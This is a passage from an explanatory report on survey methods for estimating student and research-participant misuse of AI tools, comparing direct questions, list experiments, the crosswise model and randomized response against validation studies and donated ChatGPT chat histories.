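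Small differences between the groups matter because the estimate is a difference of only about a fifth of a statement per person. One of the harmless statements was "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading." If the share of people who wear them were five percentage points higher in one group, the estimate would be off by five points. The standard error accounts for chance differences like this but not for a systematic difference between batches. The groups look similar in the characteristics Newton recorded. In the control group, 26% of students were 30 or older and 60% were white, compared with 23% and 64% in the other group, differences that chance could easily explain.

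A trial run of the survey revealed a more basic problem, which is that people can misunderstand how to answer. To check that participants were paying attention, Newton gave them six statements, five of them nonsense and one "I am a living human being," and asked how many were true. The correct answer was 1, but many people entered 5 because they gave the true statement's position in the list instead of counting. One participant wrote to apologize. Newton reworded the instructions, added an example and labeled the statements with letters. Someone who misreads a list about cheating in this way will give a meaningless answer without intending to deceive.

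The answer options also differed between the groups. In the group that saw six harmless statements and one about cheating, an answer of 7 would reveal that a student had cheated, and an answer of 0 would show that the student denied it. Newton therefore merged the two into one option, "0 or 7," and counted everyone who chose it as a 0. He expected real sevens to be very rare because 34 people in the control group had reported no true statements and only one had reported six. A single real 7 would raise the estimate by 1.1 points.

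Merging the options also gave both groups seven possible answers, worth 0 to 6 in the analysis, so students who picked at random would average 3 in either group. Their answers would therefore pull Newton's estimate towards zero rather than 50%. If 10% of his respondents had picked at random, a true rate of 24% would have come out at about 22%, so random answers can't explain why his list gave a higher figure than the direct question.

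### Students' own definitions of cheating

Both surveys asked students whether they had cheated and let them decide what counted as cheating. Besides yes and no, Newton's direct question offered the answer "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating." Slightly more students chose that answer (9.4%) than said yes (8.9%).

The list had no option for students who weren't sure, so they had to either count the statement about cheating or leave it out. If all of them had counted it and nobody had hidden anything, the list would have given about 18%, which is well within chance error of the actual 21.9%. Much of the British gap could therefore come from doubt about the rules instead of concealment. This can't explain the gap in Vietnam, where the direct question allowed only yes or no. A fairer comparison in Britain would have given students the same choices both times, or asked about a specific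 act.

Newton also asked students in the direct-question group to describe how they had used AI to cheat, if they had. About 180 gave usable answers, and roughly two-thirds of those students had answered no or unsure to the question about cheating. The most common theme, with 44 comments, was planning an assignment or getting ideas. In 29 comments, students described having AI write most of what they submitted. One of them had given ChatGPT the required document and asked it to write the essay.

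Students disagreed about whether similar uses of AI were cheating. One had used AI to turn research notes into first drafts, then edited them, and called this cheating "by technicality," explaining that dyslexia made first drafts difficult. Another had asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and a timetable to finish before the deadline, and said this wasn't cheating. A third had used it to paraphrase an essay and also said this wasn't cheating. A fourth had only asked it questions when stuck, to be sure of getting the answer right, and said this was cheating.

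Despite this, 85% of the students surveyed agreed that they knew their university's rules on AI. But without the rules for each course, nobody can tell how many of the students who said they cheated broke a rule, or how many of the others broke one without realizing it.

### Rates for smaller groups

A list experiment's estimates quickly become useless when its respondents are split into smaller groups. In Nguyen and Goto's appendix, women in their first two years of study reported an average of 1.875 true statements in the control group and 1.775 in the group whose list also included past cheating, which gives an estimated cheating rate of −10%.

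A negative rate is impossible, but the standard error is 12.7 points and the 95% interval runs from about −35% to 15%. A true rate of zero, 5% or even 15% could have produced this result by chance. The statement about cheating may also have made some of these women report fewer harmless statements, or some who had cheated may have left it out. We can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right. Nguyen and Goto correctly write that they found no proof of cheating in this group, but the survey could not have shown that there was none.

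The negative figure also exaggerates the contrast with other groups. The estimate for women in later years was 33%, with a standard error of nearly 16 points. Nguyen and Goto report the 43-point difference as statistically significant and suggest that universities manage female students more strictly in their final years. Ten of those points are there only because the first estimate is below zero, which is impossible for a real rate. The paper also compares students by gender, ethnicity and subject, and with that many comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance. The overall difference between men and women, about 25 points, was not significant at the usual 5% level.

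A much larger sample makes such comparisons feasible. With 95,000 students divided between its groups, a list experiment as noisy as the Vietnamese one would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The American survey that Igor Chirikov and his colleagues published in *Science* in May 2026 was that large. Using their indirect method, they found that at least 9% of students who used AI had cheated with it, according to Kapoor's report for the University of California. The rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

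The 9% is a share of the students who used AI, a detail that is easy to omit when quoting it. About two-thirds of the students used AI, so 9% of users would be about 6% of all students. If the 9% referred to all students, between 13% and 14% of users would have cheated.

Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey can't show whether frequent use leads students to cheat or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more often. Daily users also have about thirty times as many chances to break a rule as monthly users, which may explain part of the difference. If every chance carried the same independent risk, a rate of 7% among monthly users would imply almost 90% among daily users. The actual rate among daily users is 26%, so they may break the rules on a smaller share of occasions, even though more of them have done it at least once.

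Differences between subjects are also hard to interpret. Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), by Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University, points out that only 5% of biology students reported cheating, meaning that they had submitted AI-generated content as their own work, knowing it might not be allowed. Chan and Brownell argue that this covers essays and lab reports but not using AI to answer multiple-choice questions, and that large biology courses rely heavily on questions with one correct answer. Biology students might cheat as much as journalism students but in ways the survey didn't count. A large sample makes the estimated difference between subjects more precise but doesn't show what caused it.

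### Three rates from an earlier period

The three surveys measured different things:

| | Vietnam | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2023 | August 2024 | Spring 2024 |
| Students | Four schools at one university | Paid volunteers, second year or above | 20 public research universities |
| What they reported | Having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT | Having used AI to cheat on assessments in the last 12 months | Having submitted AI content as their own, knowing it might not be allowed |
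| Estimate | 23.7% of students | 21.9% of students | At least 9% of AI users |

Newton describes his estimate as close to the Vietnamese one. The close match is partly luck, because with standard errors this large, two surveys of identical populations would differ by more than nine points about a third of the time. The two estimates also cover different periods, since the Vietnamese students had had only six months to use ChatGPT, while the British students reported on a full year in which AI tools were widely available.

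Among students who used AI, Newton's British survey gives a cheating rate of 26.4%, with an interval from about 12% to 41%, compared with 9% in the American survey. The difference is probably more than chance, but the surveys' wording may explain much of it. A student who asked ChatGPT for an essay plan and felt guilty about it could count as a cheat in Newton's survey, while the American survey counted only students who submitted AI-generated content.

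Newton's respondents were also older than the students he wanted to represent. Only 24% were 20 or younger, compared with a target of 52%, and he ran out of younger students on Prolific before he could correct this. Adjusting for age barely changed the direct-question estimate, which rose from 8.9% to 9.2%. He then applied the list estimate to all 2.94 million students in the UK, including the first-year and postgraduate students he hadn't surveyed, and calculated that almost 650,000 had cheated. Applying the 95% interval in the same way gives a range from about 270,000 to just over a million.

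All three surveys also cover a period when AI was less capable and students used it less. Chirikov told Kapoor that his own survey felt "from a past life already." Chan and Brownell note that chatbots began to handle images and sound in May 2024, and that models able to reason through harder problems followed in September. Students could then more easily use AI for tasks that teachers had thought safe from it.

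Students also use AI more often now. In spring 2024, almost 40% of the American students used it at least monthly. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports that in 2026, 57% of American college students used it for coursework at least weekly and about one in five used it daily. If 26% of daily users still cheated, those cheats would make up about 5% of all students, nearly as large a share as all the cheats in the 2024 survey. That rate may have changed, because people who became daily users later may be less inclined to cheat than those who started early, and many courses have since changed their rules.

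## Do indirect questions get closer to the truth?

List experiments in Vietnam and Britain produced estimates of AI cheating more than twice as high as direct questions did. Researchers usually treat such a result as a success for the indirect method, based on the "more is better" assumption that the highest estimate comes from the most honest answers.

The argument works only if nobody confesses falsely. That is usually a safe assumption for a direct question, but indirect questions are more complicated, and someone who misreads one can raise the cheating estimate by mistake.

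Suppose 1,000 students answer a crosswise question about whether they have ever had a chatbot take an exam for them, and none of them has. The harmless question they answer alongside it is true of 25% of people. If everyone follows the instructions, 250 students say that their two answers are different, and the estimate is zero. Now suppose 100 of the students answer at random. About 50 of them say "different", as do 225 of the other 900, which makes 275 in all, or 27.5%. The estimate becomes:

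(0.275 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.05

An indirect survey could put cheating at 5% in a group where nobody cheated. A direct question would correctly give 0%, but anyone who assumed that higher estimates are more accurate would reject it as the worse method. To tell honest confessions from false ones, researchers need to test the questions on people whose behavior they already know.

### Cheating at dice

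Höglinger and Jann created such a group by giving people a chance to cheat. In late 2013 they recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk for a survey on "Mood and Personality" and analyzed the answers of 6,152 of them. The survey paid $1 plus a possible $2 bonus. About half played a prediction game, in which they silently guessed a number, rolled a die on the screen and reported whether they had guessed right. The others won the bonus if they reported rolling a six.

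In the prediction game, nobody could see the players' guesses, but only one player in six should win by luck. If 42% claim to have won, about 25% must have cheated, which was roughly the true rate. In the other game, the website recorded each roll, so the researchers knew which players had lied. Players could suspect that their rolls were being recorded, and only about 5% cheated.

The survey later asked players whether they had reported their result honestly. It randomly assigned each player to a direct question, the crosswise model, forced response, or the house-number method from the Swiss student survey.

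Höglinger and Jann looked for false confessions in the prediction game among players who said they had lost. Hardly anyone turns down money they have won, so these players had almost certainly been honest, and any cheating that a method found among them was false. The researchers assumed that real winners confessed falsely at the same rate. They subtracted those false confessions from the total among players who claimed to have won and attributed the rest to cheats.

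When asked directly, only 10% of the cheaters in the prediction game admitted it. Forced response did no better. The house-number method reached 15%, but chance could explain its difference from direct questioning. The crosswise model reached 28%, but it also counted about 11% of the honest players as cheaters. Its overall estimate of just over 15% was the closest to the true 25%, but about eight of those 15 points came from people who hadn't cheated.

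In the roll-a-six game, the same flaw made the crosswise model the least accurate method. It counted 12% of honest players as cheats and overestimated cheating by about eight percentage points, while the direct question came close to the true rate of 5%.

The survey also asked about shoplifting and tax evasion, but nobody knew the true rates. All three indirect methods gave higher estimates than the direct question. Without the dice games, a researcher would have concluded that every indirect method worked and that the crosswise model worked best.

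These error rates would make it hard to follow a trend. The table shows what a survey would find if students answered questions about AI cheating as the players in the prediction game answered questions about theirs:

| True rate | Direct question | Crosswise model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 50% | 5% | 19% |

The crosswise estimate is correct only when the true rate is 13%. If cheating doubled from 25% to 50%, the estimate would rise by only four points. The direct figure would double, though it would be far too low both before and after the change.

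Students won't have exactly these error rates. Mechanical Turk workers may lie more than other people or read less carefully, and falsely claiming $2 is a very particular kind of cheating. Höglinger and Jann suspect that confusion caused most of the false confessions, because the direct question produced none. They also report that the crosswise model produced false positives in a survey on organ donation with a different design and kind of sample.

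### Repairing the crosswise model

In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) defend both the original and the extended version of the model against the criticism that careless answers explain its high estimates.

The two explanations sometimes predict different results, so they can be tested. Random answers pull a crosswise estimate towards 50%, so they can't explain why it is higher than the direct figure when more than half of people admit something directly. Another test is to ask about something that people like to claim but few do, such as regular volunteering. More honesty would lower the estimate, while random answers would raise it. *Pouring water into wine* (2019) points out that earlier studies mostly asked about disapproved behavior, where honesty and random answers both raise the estimate.

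Researchers can also measure the false confessions and remove them. The check built into the extended model misses people who answer at random, but a second crosswise question about something that nobody in the group has done would catch them. Let *e* be the estimate for AI cheating and *f* the estimate for the thing nobody has done. If people make mistakes equally often on both questions, the corrected rate is:

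*q* = (*e* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

Suppose the survey finds 23% for AI cheating and 5% for the impossible behavior. The corrected rate is 0.18 / 0.90, or 20%. The formula works whether people answer at random or mix up "same" and "different". The correction makes the estimate less precise, because *f* has its own chance error. With 500 students and a harmless question that is true of one person in six, the standard error would rise from 3.1 points to about 3.9.

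This correction can't make people who cheated admit it. In the prediction game, it would have cut the crosswise estimate from just over 15% to about 6%, further below the true rate of 25%. Most of the crosswise model's apparent advantage over the direct question would have disappeared.

### Asking people with known records

Researchers can also survey people whose offenses are on record. In *Asking Sensitive Questions*, Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) interviewed 552 people in a German city who had been convicted of minor offenses. Randomized response did not produce more admissions than a direct question. Experienced interviewers got more accurate answers with the direct question but less accurate ones with randomized response.

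Removing the interviewer is a simpler change than asking indirectly, and it seems to have helped more. Preisendörfer and Wolter (2014), in *Who Is Telling the Truth?*, found that 67% of convicted people admitted their conviction in a mail survey, compared with 58% in face-to-face interviews. Höglinger and Jann describe a similar result from a survey of university graduates, whose answers researchers checked against grade records. Graduates were most likely to deny poor results when an interviewer phoned them, though many also did so online. Most surveys of AI cheating are already online, so they have this advantage even without indirect questions.

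Older studies were more favorable to randomized response. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) pooled six studies that surveyed people known to have done or experienced what they were asked about. On average, 38% gave a false answer under randomized response, 42% in face-to-face interviews, 46% by phone, 47% on paper and 62% on a computer. The phone, paper and computer figures each come from a single study. Five of the six studies compared randomized response with another method, and in two of those it did worse than face-to-face interviews. In one of the two, 28% gave false answers under randomized response and 16% face to face.

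None of these studies could detect a false confession, because everyone in them had done what they were asked about. If a method confused people so badly that they all answered at random, about half would confess, and the method would seem to have got the truth from them.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analyzed 32 studies that compared methods without knowing the true answers. By the more-is-better standard, randomized response did better on about three-quarters of the 226 questions, and its advantage was larger for more sensitive topics. They interpret this as a sign that the method works best where people most need protection. However, very sensitive behavior is often rare, and random answers inflate estimates of rare behavior most, so confused respondents could produce some of the same pattern.

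### A vote that people hid

The best result for randomized response comes from Mississippi's November 2011 referendum on the "personhood" amendment, which would have declared that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose it, but 57.6% of voters rejected it. Many people in this conservative state had apparently been unwilling to tell a pollster that they would vote no.

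Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the official result to test four methods. They phoned people listed in the state's records as having voted, and 2,655 took part. All lived in 19 counties where the no vote was higher than support for the Republican candidate for governor would suggest. In those counties, 65.3% of voters had rejected the amendment. When asked directly, 30% of respondents said they had voted no, 45% said they had voted yes, and almost 20% refused to answer or said they didn't know.

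Besides a list and randomized response, the researchers tried an endorsement experiment. Half of the respondents in this part of the survey rated Governor Phil Bryant, and the other half rated him after hearing that he had campaigned for the amendment. If hearing this lowers a person's opinion of Bryant, the person probably opposed the amendment. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate the share of no votes from the ratings.

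The table compares the county estimates, weighted to match the voters, with the official results. The total error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and variation:

| Method | Average bias (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −23.6 | 24.2 |
| List experiment | −14.9 | 16.8 |
| Endorsement experiment | +6.9 | 11.8 |
| Randomized response | +4.0 | 7.5 |

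For randomized response, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted yes. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Heads should have accounted for 50 percentage points of that, and yes voters among the half who tossed tails for the other 18.5. The estimated yes vote is therefore 18.5/50, or 37%, which leaves 63% voting no, very close to the official 65.3%.

The Mississippi result, though impressive, tells us less about AI cheating than it seems to. The embarrassing answer there was "no", and the coin forced some people to say "yes" but never "no". A survey on cheating has to make some innocent students say they cheated, and the Swiss students' refusal to do so probably ruined the forced-response estimates. The Mississippi survey avoided that problem, but its design gave opponents of the amendment little protection, because anyone who followed the instructions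 and said "no" could not have voted yes.

Some of the accuracy may have been luck. The researchers began with a practice question, which asked people to say "yes" if a coin came up heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so the right answer was always "yes", but about 8% said "no". If 8% also said "no" by mistake to the main question, the corrected share of no votes would be only about 51%. Rosenfeld and colleagues found little support for this possibility, since counties with more wrong answers to the practice question did not have higher estimates of the no vote.

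The reported coin tosses were also suspicious, because 65% of those who said how their practice toss had landed said heads. Allowing for people who said heads without tossing a coin reduced the estimated no vote to 54.9%, which is ten points too low but much closer than the estimate from the direct question.

The researchers also tested the direct question in counties where they expected people to hide their votes, so its bias of 24 points is worse than typical. They knew only the county totals, so they couldn't tell whether false answers in opposite directions had canceled out, as such answers partly did in the prediction game.

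### How much do people usually hide?

Blair and colleagues compared estimates from list experiments with those from direct questions, using 264 experiments from 92 papers. In the 196 where researchers expected people to underreport, the list estimate averaged four points higher, with a 95% interval of two to five. The average gap was eight points for vote selling and about zero for prejudice based on religion or sexual orientation. The largest gap was for support for authoritarian governments, which people overstated by about 14 points when asked directly.

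Blair and colleagues estimate that in half of all cases where researchers expect underreporting, the true bias lies between 11 points of underreporting and four points of overreporting. The gaps of 13 and 14 points in the two surveys of AI cheating are therefore unusually large. AI cheating could be an exception, but chance and the wording of the questions more likely inflated both gaps.

The four-point figure may be wrong, because these studies compare two methods with each other rather than with the true rate. In Mississippi, the list question removed only part of the bias, so the gap between it and the direct question greatly understated how many people were lying.

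Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only when four conditions hold: they have in mind someone who might judge them, think this person could learn their answer, believe the person prefers a certain answer, and expect some harm from giving a different one. The Vietnamese students, whose schools had sent them the survey, could easily have met all four. Paid British volunteers had less to fear from their universities. But people can also judge themselves, and a list can't hide their own answers from them.

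### When people misreport on lists

The basic list calculation assumes that everyone counts correctly. An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, work out what happens when some people pick a number at random. Let *J* be the number of harmless statements, *m* the average number that are true of a person, and *q* the prevalence of the sensitive behavior. A share *p*₀ of the people with the short list answer at random, and a share *p*₁ of those with the longer one. Random answers average *J*/2 on the short list and (*J* + 1)/2 on the longer one, so the difference between the two groups' averages is:

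(1 − *p*₁)(*m* + *q*) + *p*₁(*J* + 1)/2 − (1 − *p*₀)*m* − *p*₀*J*/2

If people are equally careless with both lists (*p*₀ = *p*₁ = *p*), this simplifies to *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*)/2, which has the same error as the crosswise model.

The error can be much larger if people are more careless with the longer list. Suppose there are four harmless statements, everyone with the short list answers correctly, and 10% of those with the longer list answer at random. A true rate of 20% then produces these estimates:

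| Average number of harmless statements that are true (*m*) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33% |
| 1.8 | 25% |
| 3.0 | 13% |

The same carelessness can raise or lower the estimate, depending on which statements unrelated to cheating are on the list. People who pick at random average 2.5 on the longer list, which is above the correct count in the first two rows and below it in the third.

With a list of at least three harmless statements, researchers can estimate *q*, *p*₀ and *p*₁ from how often people give each number, then check whether the pattern of answers fits the model. An and Liu did this for 19 sensitive questions from five published articles, on subjects such as politics in Hong Kong and attitudes to gay people. At the 5% significance level, 12 questions failed the test under a model with no random answers, and 10 still failed under a model with a different rate of random answers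 for each list.

Many of these surveys must have had problems other than carelessness. An and Liu think the most likely explanation is that either the groups differed from the start or the sensitive statement changed how people counted the others. The Mississippi list failed a similar test. A failed test doesn't show how far off an estimate is, and with thousands of respondents even a small distortion can make a survey fail. But each of these five articles, the only ones An and Liu could find with public data, had at least one question that failed.

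One proposal is to ask three or more related questions directly and use the pattern of answers to estimate how many people lie. This requires the answers to be independent of one another once researchers account for what each person actually did and for characteristics such as age. A student who has decided to hide AI cheating will probably deny every kind the survey asks about, which would break that assumption.

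### When a biased answer is the better one

Even if everyone answers honestly, a list experiment can be less accurate than a direct question that some people answer falsely. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise. With 1,000 respondents, it has the smaller total error only if false answers bias the direct question by more than 5.5 points. With 2,000, the threshold is four points, which is also the average underreporting they found.

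The next table applies the same reasoning to a university where 20% of students misused AI. It uses the Vietnamese list and the die from the earlier examples, and shows the total error in percentage points:

| Method | 500 students | 2,000 students | 10,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, one in four misusers denies it | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Direct question, half of misusers deny it | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
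| List, everyone answers correctly | 9.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Die, everyone follows the instructions | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Die, 10% say "no" whatever it shows | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

With 500 students, the list is barely more accurate than a direct question that half of the misusers answer falsely, and much less accurate than one that only a quarter answer falsely. The die looks like the best choice if all students follow its rules. If a tenth of them refuse to say "yes" when the roll requires it, the die is about as inaccurate as the direct question with a quarter of misusers lying, and a larger sample hardly helps.

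A researcher who only wants to compare groups may not need to remove the bias. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that if the bias is the same in both groups of an experiment, the difference between the groups will still be right. A direct question could therefore be the better choice for a university testing whether a new exam format reduces cheating. But the bias has to be equal in percentage points. If half of the students who cheat always deny it, a fall from 20% to 10% will look like a fall from 10% to 5%. The university would correctly conclude that cheating had halved, but would underestimate how many students had stopped.

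### Which method suits which behavior

Asking students directly about a specific act in an anonymous online survey is probably the most accurate way to measure common rule-breaking that they don't consider very serious, such as having a chatbot draft part of an essay. People usually underreport behavior that carries little stigma only modestly, and direct questions avoid the false confessions and noise that indirect methods add.

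The evidence best supports randomized response for acts that carry heavy penalties and that a fair number of people commit, such as using AI in a supervised exam. It outperformed the alternatives in Mississippi and, by a small margin, in the older studies. But it did not improve estimates with convicted Germans or in the dice games, so a survey should include a practice round and a question with a known answer. A list experiment is a reasonable alternative only with several thousand respondents, and even then it may miss many cases. The crosswise model needs a question about something nobody has done, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of its estimate reflects actual cases.

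None of these methods has a good record for rare behavior, such as making sexual deepfakes of classmates. If 1% of students had done it and the crosswise model made the same errors as in the dice games, the estimate would be about 11%. Forced response could easily give a negative estimate. A direct question will miss most people who lie, but it gives a minimum if few others say "yes" by mistake.

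Among cheats in the dice games who were asked directly, about 70% admitted cheating when the website could have recorded their roll, compared with 10% when nobody could know. The indirect methods did not make answers in these games more honest and may have made them less so. Höglinger and Jann suggest that the protection meant to encourage honest answers also made it safe to lie.

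## Donated chat histories: comparing answers with records

The dice games and the interviews with convicted people tested survey answers against known behavior, but none of that behavior involved AI. Chat histories make such a test possible for AI use. Chatbots usually store a user's past conversations with the date and time. In data donation, people download records like these and give them to researchers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, used this right to collect the ChatGPT histories of 300 people. They point out that the donors wrote their messages before any researcher asked for them, so the donors had no reason to behave differently for the study.

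A chat history rarely shows misuse by itself. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that coursework was about as common as paid work. Researchers need a second record to connect a chat to a particular piece of work.

### Matching chats to paid studies

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, found such a record on Prolific, the paid research website. Its workers can download a list of the studies they have taken, with start and finish times. The researchers requested these lists from 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier project. They received 425, of which 408 were usable. The lists covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, or about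 1,750 per worker.

For each submission, the researchers checked whether the worker had sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing the study. They left out submissions that took more than two hours, because a worker may have left the study open and chatted about something else. They also left out any that fell before the first message in a worker's chat history or after the last, since missing chats would have looked like honest work. In 12,564 cases (1.8%), the worker had sent at least one message during the study.

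Some of those messages had nothing to do with the study, since a worker might ask for a recipe while a survey is open in another tab. The researchers therefore used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check each exchange against the study's title. It classified whether the exchange was about the study and whether ChatGPT had supplied anything that could answer part of it. A submission counted as affected if at least one exchange met both criteria. Exchanges didn't count if ChatGPT only explained the instructions or polished an answer whose substance the worker had already supplied. The model marked 7,100 submissions as affected.

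To check the model, the lead author classified a random 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with it on 88. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Because a little over half of the overlapping submissions were affected, two people guessing in those proportions would agree about half the time. Kappa is therefore about (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.76, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable agreement, but using a second person who had not helped design the categories would have been a stricter test.

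### Many people, few submissions

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in July 2026. They asked 504 of them directly about the statement "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study." The rest saw it in a double-list experiment. The surveys and the records gave very different figures:

| Measure | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used AI on a study, direct question | 504 workers | 11.3% |
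| Ever used AI on a study, double list | 1,996 workers | 14.2% |
| Ever used ChatGPT on a study, records | 408 weekly ChatGPT users | 68.4% |
| Used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions, records | The same 408 | 13.5% |
| Submissions with ChatGPT help, records | 712,930 submissions by the same 408 | 1.00% |

The last three rows describe the same people's behavior. Most had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, yet 99% of their submissions showed no sign of it. Over so many submissions, most workers will eventually use it at least once even if they use it very rarely. If every submission had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of involving ChatGPT, 83% of workers with 1,750 submissions would have used it at least once. The share of people who have ever done something therefore depends heavily on how long researchers watch them, but the share of submissions that involve it doesn't.

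The top 5% of workers (21 people) made 64% of the affected submissions, averaging more than 200 each. The other 258 workers with any affected submissions averaged about ten. Without the top 21, the rate would have been 0.40% instead of 1.00%. Prolific could therefore prevent most of this use by finding a small number of people.

The rate will differ from 1% in some studies. Help from ChatGPT was more common in studies that took longer or paid better, and earlier estimates from single studies ranged from 0% to 35%, partly because some researchers chose tasks that invite AI use. In 55% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT provided content for a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or a preference, which the researchers presumably wanted from a person.

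Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions they made a decision on, compared with 99.7% of the others. A count of AI use based on rejected submissions would have included at most about 30 of the 7,100 cases, an even smaller share than the hypothetical university in the first section caught.

Sehgal and colleagues counted any help from ChatGPT, whether or not the study allowed it, so not all of these 7,100 submissions are misuse. They could usually see a study's rules only if the worker had pasted them into the chat. They confirmed an explicit ban in 61 affected submissions. One of these workers withdrew, and the other 60 were paid. The true number of violations could be far higher, but nobody can work it out from the chats.

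### Did the survey questions fail?

The survey's 11.3% and the records' 68.4% are not directly comparable, because the survey covered all kinds of workers and the records covered only weekly ChatGPT users. In September 2026 the researchers asked 500 of the survey's respondents how often they used ChatGPT, and 63.4% said at least weekly. If 68.4% of these weekly users had used it on a study and nobody else had, the share among all workers would be 0.634 × 0.684, or about 43%. This rough calculation combines different groups of people, but taken at face value it means that the direct question missed about three-quarters of the workers who had used AI, and the list missed two-thirds.

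Mistakes by the classifier could explain part of the gap, and they affect the share of people much more than the share of submissions. GPT-5.6 Luna judged only the overlapping submissions, about 31 per donor, but one wrong label among them is enough to count a worker who never used ChatGPT on a study as one who did. Suppose the human was right in all 12 disagreements, and the model wrongly marked six submissions and missed another six. The errors would cancel out in the total, leaving the 1% unchanged. But six wrong labels among some 45 unaffected submissions is an error rate of about 13%. At that rate, a worker who had chatted about other things during five studies would have a 50% chance of at least one wrong label, rising to 75% after ten studies. The model may instead have mostly missed real use, or its mistakes may have clustered in a few workers, but the 68.4% is much less reliable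 than the 1%.

The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 2,884 people who qualified for the original project, 767 donated their chats, and only 408 (14% of those who qualified) ended up in the analysis. Such losses are normal. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users to donate data. About 80% said they were willing, but only a third of those completed the donation, according to Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*. Donors can also differ from other people in ways that affect the results. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users who donated their chats disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot than users who didn't.

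This could bias the Prolific figure in either direction. Workers with something to hide may have refused, which would make the estimate too low. But the donors had all used ChatGPT for at least a month and had taken many studies, so they had more chances to use it on one. Sehgal and colleagues asked for the Prolific records months after collecting the chats, without telling people they had been selected because of their earlier donation. Those who declined had used ChatGPT about as often as those who agreed, which is somewhat reassuring. However, this comparison excludes the larger number who never donated their chats.

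Donors would have to differ greatly from other weekly users for selection to explain the whole gap. If the rate among weekly users in general were only half the rate among donors, the figure for all workers would still be about 22%. That is almost twice the estimate from direct questioning and above the upper end of the list estimate's 95% interval (18.7%).

### Forgetting, hiding and counting differently

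Many workers who said no may have been answering honestly, since someone who used ChatGPT on ten studies out of 1,750 over three years could easily have forgotten. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that people often misjudge how they use AI. Before donating their chats, 52 people ranked eight ways they might have used AI for personal questions, such as having it make a decision or edit something they had written. Only 12 correctly named the one they used most, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. People tended to overrate the uses where they did the thinking themselves and underrate those where the AI did it for them, so vanity may have played a part. But they had little reason to lie, since they knew the researchers were about to check, and 51 of the 52 accepted the results as accurate once they saw them.

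Small tasks seem especially easy to overlook. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), an experiment on how well people judge their own use of AI, participants predicted they would use it on 20% of the easy tasks but used it on 38%. The experiment tested their predictions, not their memories, but people who don't expect to use AI for a simple task may not notice when they do.

The share of regular users is consistent with occasional users forgetting that they had used AI. Among the donors, 13.5% were regular users, meaning they had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions. If the same share of all weekly users, and nobody else, were regular users, they would make up about 9% of Prolific workers, slightly fewer than the 11% who admitted using AI. We would expect roughly this survey result if regular users admitted it and most occasional users forgot, but also if half of the regular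 users lied and some occasional users remembered. Nobody asked the 408 donors the survey question, so we can't tell these cases apart.

The small difference between the two survey methods suggests that shame isn't the main cause of the 32-point gap between the direct answers and the rough 43%. A list can hide the answers of people who don't want to admit using AI, but it doesn't help people who have forgotten using it. The list raised the direct figure by only three points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 8, and even eight points would explain only a quarter of the gap. But people who are hiding something don't always answer truthfully even with a list, as the Mississippi referendum showed, and Prolific workers may be particularly careful on the website that pays them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used AI to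 fill it in, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Every Prolific participant said no, while 38.8% of those on Mechanical Turk said yes.

The survey and the records also measured slightly different things. A worker who asked ChatGPT a question, disagreed with the reply and wrote something else could truthfully deny having had help. The records would probably count that submission as assisted, because they show what ChatGPT offered but not what the worker did with it. Some studies have participants use a chatbot, which a worker may see as part of the study rather than as help with it.

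Use of other chatbots makes the gap harder to explain. The survey asked about any AI tool, but the researchers collected only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the donors used another AI service more than once a month. Complete records could only have raised the 68.4%, and they could also have raised the 1%. If workers used other services on studies as often as they used ChatGPT, and on different studies, 2% of submissions would be affected.

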